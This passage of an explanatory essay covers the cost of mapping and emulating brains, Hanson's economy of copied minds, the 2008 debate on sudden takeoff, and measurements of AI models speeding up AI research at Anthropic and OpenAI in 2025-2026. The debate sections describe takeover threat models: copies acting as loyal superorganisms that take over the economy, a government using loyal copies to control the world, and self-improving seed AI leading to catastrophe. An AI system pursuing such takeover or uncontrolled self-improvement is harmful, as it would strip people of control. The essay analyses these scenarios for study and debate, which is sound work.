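A map of 70 million neurons for $100 million would cost about $1.43 per neuron. At the same price, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $123 billion. The result depends heavily on the cost per neuron, for which Schons gives several figures:

| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Mouse brain | Human brain |
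|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Proofreading a rodent neuron today | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals such as flies | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | Schons's target for a mouse map costing about $1 billion | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1.43 | A mouse map for $100 million | $100 million | $123 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a human map costing about $1 billion | $700,000 | $860 million |

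The first map of the worm *C. elegans*, in the 1980s, cost about $16,500 per neuron. That cost took around forty years to fall 165-fold, to $100 for small animals. Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would require a further 70-fold fall from that $100, or a 700-fold fall from the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would then require the cost per neuron to fall about another 123-fold.

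Scaling the cost by brain volume gives a higher figure than scaling it by number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the volume of a mouse brain at 10,000 times that of a fly's, and that of a human brain at 30 million times. That makes a human brain about 3,000 times as large as a mouse's, though it has only about 1,200 times as many neurons. If a mouse map costs $100 million, scaling by volume puts a human one at $300 billion. Volume is probably the better guide if the new techniques succeed, because software would then do the proofreading, whose cost depends on the number and length of the branches. Most of the remaining cost would be for imaging and storage, which depend on the amount of tissue.

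Wellcome expected a mouse map to fill 500 petabytes. At 3,000 times that size, a human map would fill 1.5 zettabytes, or 1.5 billion terabytes. Google Research estimates that a human map could need as much as one zettabyte and considers this beyond current technology.

Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage. But he also suggests that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. An emulation requires more than a map, so the lower figure only makes sense if the price of mapping falls much further. He expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, but says it could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. He says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer than he forecasts.

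He doubts that AI will shorten these times much. AI can trace neurons, but technicians still have to prepare, cut, stain and image the tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can do so.

### Finding out what the neurons do

Once the map was finished, modellers would still have to find the numbers that determine how each neuron and synapse behaves, which the 2008 roadmap described as the hardest step. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 such numbers. At 10,000 per neuron, a model of a mouse brain would need 700 billion, close to the number of parameters in the largest AI models of late 2025. AI developers can set their parameters by training on text, but a brain modeller needs values that match the animal.

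Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, fitted many of these numbers for a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Their simulator calculates how a small change to each number would alter the network's activity, so a training program can adjust all of them step by step until the activity matches recordings. They combined electron microscope maps, electrical measurements of single cells and synapses, and recordings from living mice. Training takes only about ten hours on one graphics processor, but the measurements are hard to get, and the model covers about a thousandth of the mouse brain's neurons.

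Researchers can now record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times today's rate. Recording a human brain at the same frequency would take 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times today's rate.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that growth continued, recording a whole mouse brain would become possible in about 40 years and a whole human brain in about 85. At the faster rate since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years, it would take about 24 years for the mouse brain and 50 for the human one.

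Both extrapolations are optimistic, because recording a mammal's brain runs into physical limits that mapping does not. Laboratories can map faster by buying more microscopes, since technicians can slice a dead brain, divide the slices among a thousand microscopes and re-image any slice that came out badly. Recording requires a living, intact brain, whose activity lasts only a moment, and a thousand microscopes cannot fit over one mouse's head. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, which limits how many a brain can hold. Light reaches only a shallow region, so researchers must remove or pierce the tissue above deeper neurons to see them.

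Schons thinks many experts expect automated proofreading to work soon, whereas recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible over the same period. Researchers would then have complete maps of brains whose activity they had only sampled. For human brains, the samples would be even smaller, because the best methods rely on altering an animal's genes and opening its skull.

The 2025 survey proposed learning from smaller animals how structure determines function. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope. That project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons considers inferring activity from structure in this way speculative but promising. In an early success, MICrONS confirmed that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, but this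 tendency does not determine how any single neuron behaves.

Because no single animal or person will supply enough data, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many individuals and without anyone's memories or personality. This would disappoint people who hope to be uploaded, and it could also make emulation less useful for speeding up research. Skills depend on connections that each person's learning has shaped, and there is no reason to think that combining the synapses of several engineers would produce an engineer. A generic emulation might have to learn engineering from scratch, as a software mind does.

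## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

A generic emulation might need years of training before it could do research, but a faithful copy of a trained engineer could start work at once. The economist Robin Hanson has written about the consequences since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compared uploading to porting a program, or moving it to a different kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port the program without knowing how it works. Engineers with a good model of each small part of the brain could likewise run a whole brain without knowing how the parts produce thought.

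Hanson developed the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. He assumes that emulation will arrive within roughly a century and before human-level AI.

### Copies for hire

Hanson's 1994 example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers are well paid, she might agree even if the copy has to start life in debt for its hardware.

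Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year and running a copy costs $20,000. Each copy earns $80,000 more than it costs, so lenders will finance another, and each new copy lowers the wage a little. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest that some capable emulation will accept. A handful of willing lawyers would be enough to push the wage that low, because each could supply as many copies as the market would take.

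Parents need about twenty years to raise a worker, whereas a copied mind is ready immediately. The emulated population could therefore grow as fast as factories could make hardware for it. Hanson expects wages to fall steeply for everyone while total wealth rises. People who own shares or property could live on their investments, but those who own little and rely on wages would lose out. He suggests taxing emulations to compensate them.

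Lenders would choose to copy the most productive people willing to work for little. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Selecting workers this way would greatly raise the average ability of the workforce, but only to the level of the best people scanned.

### A doubling every month

In an industrial economy, companies can build machines faster than families can raise workers. Each extra machine has fewer people to run it, so it adds less to output than the one before. If factories could also produce workers, this limit on growth would disappear, and the economy could grow as fast as it could turn its output into more computers, factories and power stations.

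Hanson also argues from history. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate, and in his 2008 blog post *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expects emulations to do the same. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that the economy might double every month, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. In a 2016 critique for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called the monthly doubling the book's craziest claim. He found the book's reasoning not very rigorous, even granting that emulation is possible.

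The typical emulation in the book runs about a thousand times as fast as a person, so a calendar month would feel like 83 years to it. An economy that doubled every month would therefore grow by only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, well below the growth of the world economy in recent decades. Monthly doubling therefore doesn't require each worker to be unusually inventive. The assumption that mines, power stations and chip factories could expand that quickly is more doubtful.

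### A research department of copies

If a company scanned one good chip designer and ran 1,000 copies of her at 100 times normal speed, the copies would do 100,000 years of work in a calendar year. If level 4 of the 2008 roadmap is detailed enough, they would need 10²³ operations a second, or 500 of the 200,000-chip clusters described earlier. The roadmap's memory estimate also works out to 500 clusters. At level 5, they would need the computing power of five million clusters.

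One cluster would have enough memory for two copies. If it could use its peak speed, it could run both at 100 times normal speed, and together they would do 200 years of work a year. That would be valuable but would not transform a field in which several hundred people already work. With the 2025 survey's higher estimate of the computing power needed, the total falls to 20 years of work a year.

The first emulation might be even less useful. In a post that followed Hanson's, the economist James Miller suggested that someone would build it for the prestige, long before it made commercial sense. He calculated that $300 million would rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, which might be long enough to prove that the emulation worked. The emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of thinking. Until computing became cheaper, a company that wanted more research would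 do better to hire people.

Hanson expects engineers to find ways to run emulations with several orders of magnitude less computing power, because the first ones would probably include biological detail that makes no difference. By the roadmap's estimates, a level 4 emulation needs 10,000 times less computing power than a level 5 one. In 1994 Hanson assumed 10¹⁵ instructions a second for each brain, which is 1,000 times lower than the level 4 estimate. He also thinks the easy reductions would come first and further ones would soon be hard to find.

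Savings like these would provide more copies or more speed, but each chip designer would be no better at designing chips than on the day of her scan. Extra speed might not help much at first. Hanson points out that people learn most of a job by working with colleagues, and the first emulations' colleagues would mostly be people working at human speed. He also suspects that an emulation might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a thousand years of experience. At 100 times normal speed, it would reach that age in ten years or less. Its employer would then have to start again from a younger saved copy and lose whatever the emulation had learned after that copy was made.

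### Changing the mind itself

An emulation running at human speed could outdo the best human engineer only if its thinking were changed. Programmers usually write software in named parts, with comments that explain them, but a scanned brain has no such documentation. Engineers modifying the emulation would know how each synapse responds to a signal but not what it contributes to someone's grasp of geometry. One skill may depend on millions of synapses that also serve other purposes, so a change that improved it could damage something else. Hanson notes that even evolution mostly left the old parts of the brain alone and added new ones around them.

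Trial and error can work without a theory. Hanson suggested in 1994 that experimenters could give emulations the equivalent of psychoactive drugs and rerun each experiment from the same starting point. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, extended this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He imagines thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, each with different training or a different software change. The experimenters would test them all, copy the best and delete the rest. Because the copies would start out identical, this would avoid Pearce's difficulty that hardly any two human subjects have the same genes.

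Shulman expects most changes to the software to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. If one change in 10,000 raises productivity by 1 per cent, doubling the emulation's productivity would take 70 successful changes and therefore about 700,000 tests. If each test takes a month of the emulation's time, a company with one cluster would need about 290 years, while the company with 500 clusters would finish in seven months. The real number of tests could be much higher, because a month may be too short to detect a 1 per cent gain, and changes that help individually may do harm when combined.

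Nearly every one of those tests would also create a damaged or unimproved mind and then delete it. In 2008, Hanson proposed a milder version, in which engineers try many ways to simplify the emulation and check that it stays sane. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an economist should at least mention when a plan involves torture and murder. Hanson replied that experiments on a willing emulation, or on oneself, were not obviously unethical.

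### Copies that act as one organisation

Experiments like these would be easier with copies that did not mind being deleted. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In an Oxford seminar in January 2010, he applied the same argument to software minds, which could also be copied cheaply.

The simplest advantage would be avoiding the output that people lose to fatigue, boredom, distraction and sleep. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times as productive at tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also protect its trade secrets without relying on the courts, because every copy would begin with the same loyalties and none would run long enough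 to change them. He argues that in a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would allow such groups to outbid other emulations for computers and take over most of the economy.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts and property rights would provide most of these gains. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He also doubts that values can be kept uniform at large scale. A firm's employees are usually more united than a nation's citizens, and he sees no reason why copying would extend that unity to a whole civilisation.

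His best objection is that copies working on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the organisation keeps returning to a single saved state, it loses those adaptations. The loss might be small for routine work but would be serious in research, because the notes a copy leaves for its successor cannot convey all the judgement it has gained from months of working on a problem.

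### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden takeoffs on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts in an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an intelligence explosion that takes one project far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected emulations to speed up the whole economy. He thought information would leak between projects, rivals would catch up, and a leading nation might at most become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution.

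Yudkowsky's first reaction was that emulations are only people in silicon, so Hanson's scenario was "more of the same but faster". But Hanson had also predicted that emulations would become much cheaper to run. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make emulation software a thousand times more efficient without driving the emulations insane would understand it well enough to make them more intelligent. Hanson replied that most of the savings would come from removing unnecessary detail. This is a good reply as far as it goes, since engineers can find out by experiment that an emulation runs just as well without modelling some chemical, and still not know how to improve its reasoning.

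Shulman thought that a sudden takeoff could happen even if the emulations never became more intelligent. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he considers the moment when a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it costs to hire one. From then on, its research is limited by its supply of computers and no longer by its supply of experts. His model has three quantities:

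- s, the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations;
- h, the amount of hardware the project has;
- e, the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises.

Knowledge then grows at the rate ds/dt = h × e(s).

Suppose people needed 5,000 researcher-years to make the first affordable emulation, and the project then obtains enough hardware to do the work of a million researchers at human speed. At level 4, about 5,000 of the clusters would have the computing power for this but enough memory for only 10,000 copies, so each copy would have to run at 100 times human speed. The project would then do another 5,000 researcher-years of work in less than two days. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, both would double about every 1.3 days.

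If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge takes 1.4 times as long as the last. Yet ten doublings would take less than four months and make emulations run 32 times more efficiently. With hardware for only a thousand emulated researchers, the same progress would take 310 years.

Shulman concludes that a large enough hardware base causes an intelligence explosion, but his equation supports the narrower claim that more hardware makes everything happen sooner without turning diminishing returns into increasing ones. In the model, a million copies are also a million times as useful as one, although they would share blind spots, like the copies of Ava.

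Hanson accused Shulman of "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a project that uses its emulations for its own research gives up the wages they could have earned elsewhere, so its researchers cost it as much as they would cost anyone else. Yudkowsky said the project would still be getting its researchers at wholesale prices while its rivals paid retail.

Hanson's point holds for the first few copies, which could all earn the market wage. It is weaker for a million copies, because his own lawyer example shows that the wage would collapse if the project hired them all out. Once the market was full, using further copies for research would cost little more than the hardware.

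They also disagreed about how long anyone could keep such a lead. Shulman expected a government to seize the technology, scan people chosen for their loyalty, and use the copies to gain control of the world. Hanson thought this sounded paranoid. He pointed out that even twins fight, and doubted that early copies would be loyal enough to support such a cartel.

### Emulations as AI researchers

Shulman asked Hanson when software minds would appear. Shulman imagined an emulation that does a hundred years of AI study in eight hours and is then copied a million times, with each copy running at a thousand times normal speed. He asked whether those copies could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month, when they would also have working emulations of human minds to experiment on. By the roadmap's figures for level 4, such a workforce would need the computing power of five million clusters,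 so this could not happen soon after the first emulation.

A smaller workforce might still be enough. Suppose 10,000 people would need another 380 years to build human-level AI, which is 3.8 million years of work. The 500 clusters from the earlier example would provide that much work in 38 years. Shulman's workforce would provide it in less than a day and a half, though its experiments would take much longer. Emulation could therefore bring human-level AI centuries sooner, even if AI is as difficult as Hanson believes. In Chalmers's terms, emulation would have helped people find an extendible method, although it is not extendible itself.

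Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, diagram the events that could lead to a disaster. They include emulations and AI of novel design as two main types of "seed AI", a first system that can begin to improve itself. Human brains can design AIs, so an emulation presumably could too, and it could also improve itself by moving to more or faster hardware. Barrett and Baum do not estimate how likely either route is.

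In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon said that emulation "is not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. Hanson had accepted in 1994 that the era of uploads would end when human-level AI became affordable or when people learned enough to redesign their own minds. He wrote in *The Age of Em* that the era might last only a year or two, which would feel like one or two thousand years to emulations running a thousand times faster than people.

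### Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first

Hanson worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, and the experience convinced him that designing a mind is one of the hardest tasks people could attempt. Computers, however, kept improving whether or not anyone understood intelligence. He therefore expected that computers would be powerful enough to run a brain well before anyone could write an equally capable program, and that people would port human minds to computers in the meantime.

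In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces, Hanson gives another reason to expect slow progress. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where the overall design matters less than many useful details. If intelligence is like that, no single insight will produce it, but copying a brain would capture the details without anyone having to invent them.

In 2012 Hanson began asking experts with about twenty years in a field of AI how far their field had come towards human ability in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reports that he and several colleagues in probability research put their own field's progress at 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, Wendy Hall less than 1 per cent for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie 20 per cent for language. At a constant rate, a field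 that covers 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years needs another 380 years to cover the rest, and Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

AI researchers who predict a date directly usually give a much earlier one. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that they expected human-level AI within thirty or forty years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* then compared Hanson's results with a larger survey from 2016 that also asked researchers how far their fields had come:

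| Who answered | Number of answers | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |

In an email exchange with AI Impacts in February 2020, Hanson pointed out that he asked only people with at least twenty years of experience. The table confirms that this makes a difference, but not that the longer forecasts are better. If progress has recently sped up, an average over twenty years will include many slow years. Among the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), four experts reported acceleration, all of them in 2014 or later. Three of them told Hanson it had happened only in the past few years.

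Extrapolating in a straight line can also go badly wrong when growth compounds. Someone who starts with $1,000 and doubles it every two years will pass $1 million after twenty years. After ten years they have $32,000, about 3 per cent of the way, and if they extrapolated in a straight line they would expect to wait over 300 more years.

Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first has fared badly so far. The most impressive demonstration he saw in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences, and human judges rated only 27 per cent of those sentences true. AI models now describe videos, translate between languages and write working programs, while no one has mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone emulated one. Hanson was right that nobody would soon understand intelligence well enough to program it by hand. But developers did not need that understanding, because a neural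 network can learn a mass of useful detail from its training data. Emulating a brain therefore no longer seems the only way to build intelligence without a theory of it.

In a research proposal published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Hanson listed a steady accumulation of software tools and a breakthrough in the design of minds as two ways, besides emulation, that AI might first reach human level. He offered to spend three years studying a scenario of steady accumulation.

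The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall disputed the premise of *The Age of Em* in a September 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's post. He agreed with Hanson that one self-improving machine was unlikely to leave everyone else behind. But he thought once AI began to work, money and talent would pour into it, as they had into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France, and the results would attract still more. He wrote that "something of the kind appears to be happening in AI now."

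## AI systems doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

Hall expected early successes in AI to attract money and talent. By 2026, those successes had also let companies that train AI models use them to help make the next ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published the most about this. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to count.

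### What the loop looks like

A model like Claude is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To make a new one, engineers write training code, collect data and test changes on small networks. They apply the successful changes in the main training run, which sets the new model's weights, and then test the result. An existing model can help with most of this by writing the code, running the small experiments, interpreting the results and proposing new methods. Once the new model is ready, it takes over the same work.

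The term "self-improvement" covers three things that people often confuse. The first is self-modification, in which a running system changes its own weights. Today's research agents don't do this. Claude, for example, can edit the programs around it and leave notes for a later session, but its weights stay fixed while it works. The second is building a successor, which means helping to make a different model, as research agents do every day. The third is getting better at improving, which means that each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did. An intelligence explosion depends on this third kind, and building successors does not guarantee it. A model could write every line of its successor's code while the gains got smaller each time, as in Chalmers's series that never exceeds 21 per cent.

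*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a workshop it held in July 2025, broadly defines automated AI research as any use of AI that speeds up AI research. Some experts see this as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The definition would include a program that completes a line of code, so it matters which parts of the work a model does and how much faster the whole process becomes.

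### Writing code

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Favaro and Clark consider the 80 per cent figure conservative because some of the remaining lines come from other programs, not from people.

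The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

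Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the eightfold rise in a personal post on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. A commenter gave the example of engineers who originally spent half their time on things other than coding. If every project needs a fixed amount of both, even instant coding could only double their output. By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise would be possible only if the other work had taken no more than an eighth of their time. That seems too little for research, so engineers probably now use more code for each project and take on jobs they would once have skipped.

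### Running experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

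This is good evidence that the models have improved at a well-defined part of AI research. But it is of little use for estimating how fast Anthropic can train its own models, because the possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Favaro and Clark warn against concluding that the company could train its largest models 52 times as fast, which would mean finishing a year's training in a week.

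A longer project tested whether agents could also design experiments. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Anthropic asked a group of agents to investigate how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured their success by how much of the gap they recovered between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 per cent and 80 per cent, a method that reached 70 per cent would recover half the gap.

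Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison partly measures effort. The agents proposed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

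### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. Its staff collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64 per cent in April 2026.

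These were moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the 64 and 20 per cent rates held for research in general, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more often than not only if the researcher went wrong in over two-thirds of all decisions. The models have improved, but researchers who usually make good choices would still do better by following their own judgement.

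Favaro and Clark accept that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. They argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so agents without good judgement could still speed up that progress considerably. But they also report that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Anthropic now has another copy of Claude read each change first.

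### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. As Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
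| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved |

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human help.

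The word "leads" suggests more independence than the definition does, since a person still gives the instruction and supervises the work. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The quarter of the work that Claude leads may also account for less than a quarter of the progress if it consists of the most routine tasks.

### OpenAI's research intern

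OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. A success in these figures may therefore include a person's corrections as well as the agent's work. The agent can still save that person time, but one person can supervise only a limited number of agents that need correcting.

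An independent test was less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they fit Anthropic's admission that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at directing it.

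In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. If he is right, improvement on other tests has not carried over to these tasks. His argument is based on OpenAI's measurements, so it does not directly contradict evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic's unreleased models are further ahead of its public ones than outsiders knew in September.

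### How long a task can be

METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours about two years later.

METR reported only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, METR would have to extrapolate to find the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Estimates of shorter horizons were already highly uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit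 of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to limited data.

A horizon at 50 per cent is also a poor guide to how long a model can work unsupervised. If a project consists of five such tasks, each dependent on the one before, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. At an 80 per cent success rate the chance is 33 per cent, but Opus 4.5's horizon at that rate was only 27 minutes. One would expect agents with such a gap between their 50 and 80 per cent horizons to need frequent human intervention.

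### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether research as a whole has sped up. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed answer from outside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

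METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It compared how fast the company's best scores had risen before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

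METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. The pace rose by 90 per cent, and AI's share of that is 72 percentage points, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4 times.

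Anthropic had been more cautious in September, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on tests of the model, found no sustained doubling of the pace that the company could attribute to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the same card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that were still unreleased. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is also below a doubling, so its findings are closer to those in the September card than the headline figures suggest. But a doubling caused by AI is now well within the range of uncertainty.

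METR's estimate of a 1.9-times acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would make 1.9 too high.

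As with chess ratings, the result also depends on the scale, and a different way of combining the test scores could make the same progress look steadier. Chan and Huamani report another of METR's caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which is that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Messier tasks, such as choosing a research direction, are harder to define.

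According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster individual does not mean an equally faster company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

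Even if the employees are right, Anthropic's overall pace might only double. Suppose they do their own tasks 12 times as fast, but these tasks used to take 55 per cent of each round of research, and the rest was spent waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. Each round would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or just under half.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can therefore see the main measurement but must trust METR for much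 of its interpretation. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

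Company figures can apparently understate progress as well as exaggerate it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for automated research.

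According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to AI speeding up AI research over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. People still do the parts of the work that agents cannot. METR was told that most of the acceleration came from AI assistance and little from fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

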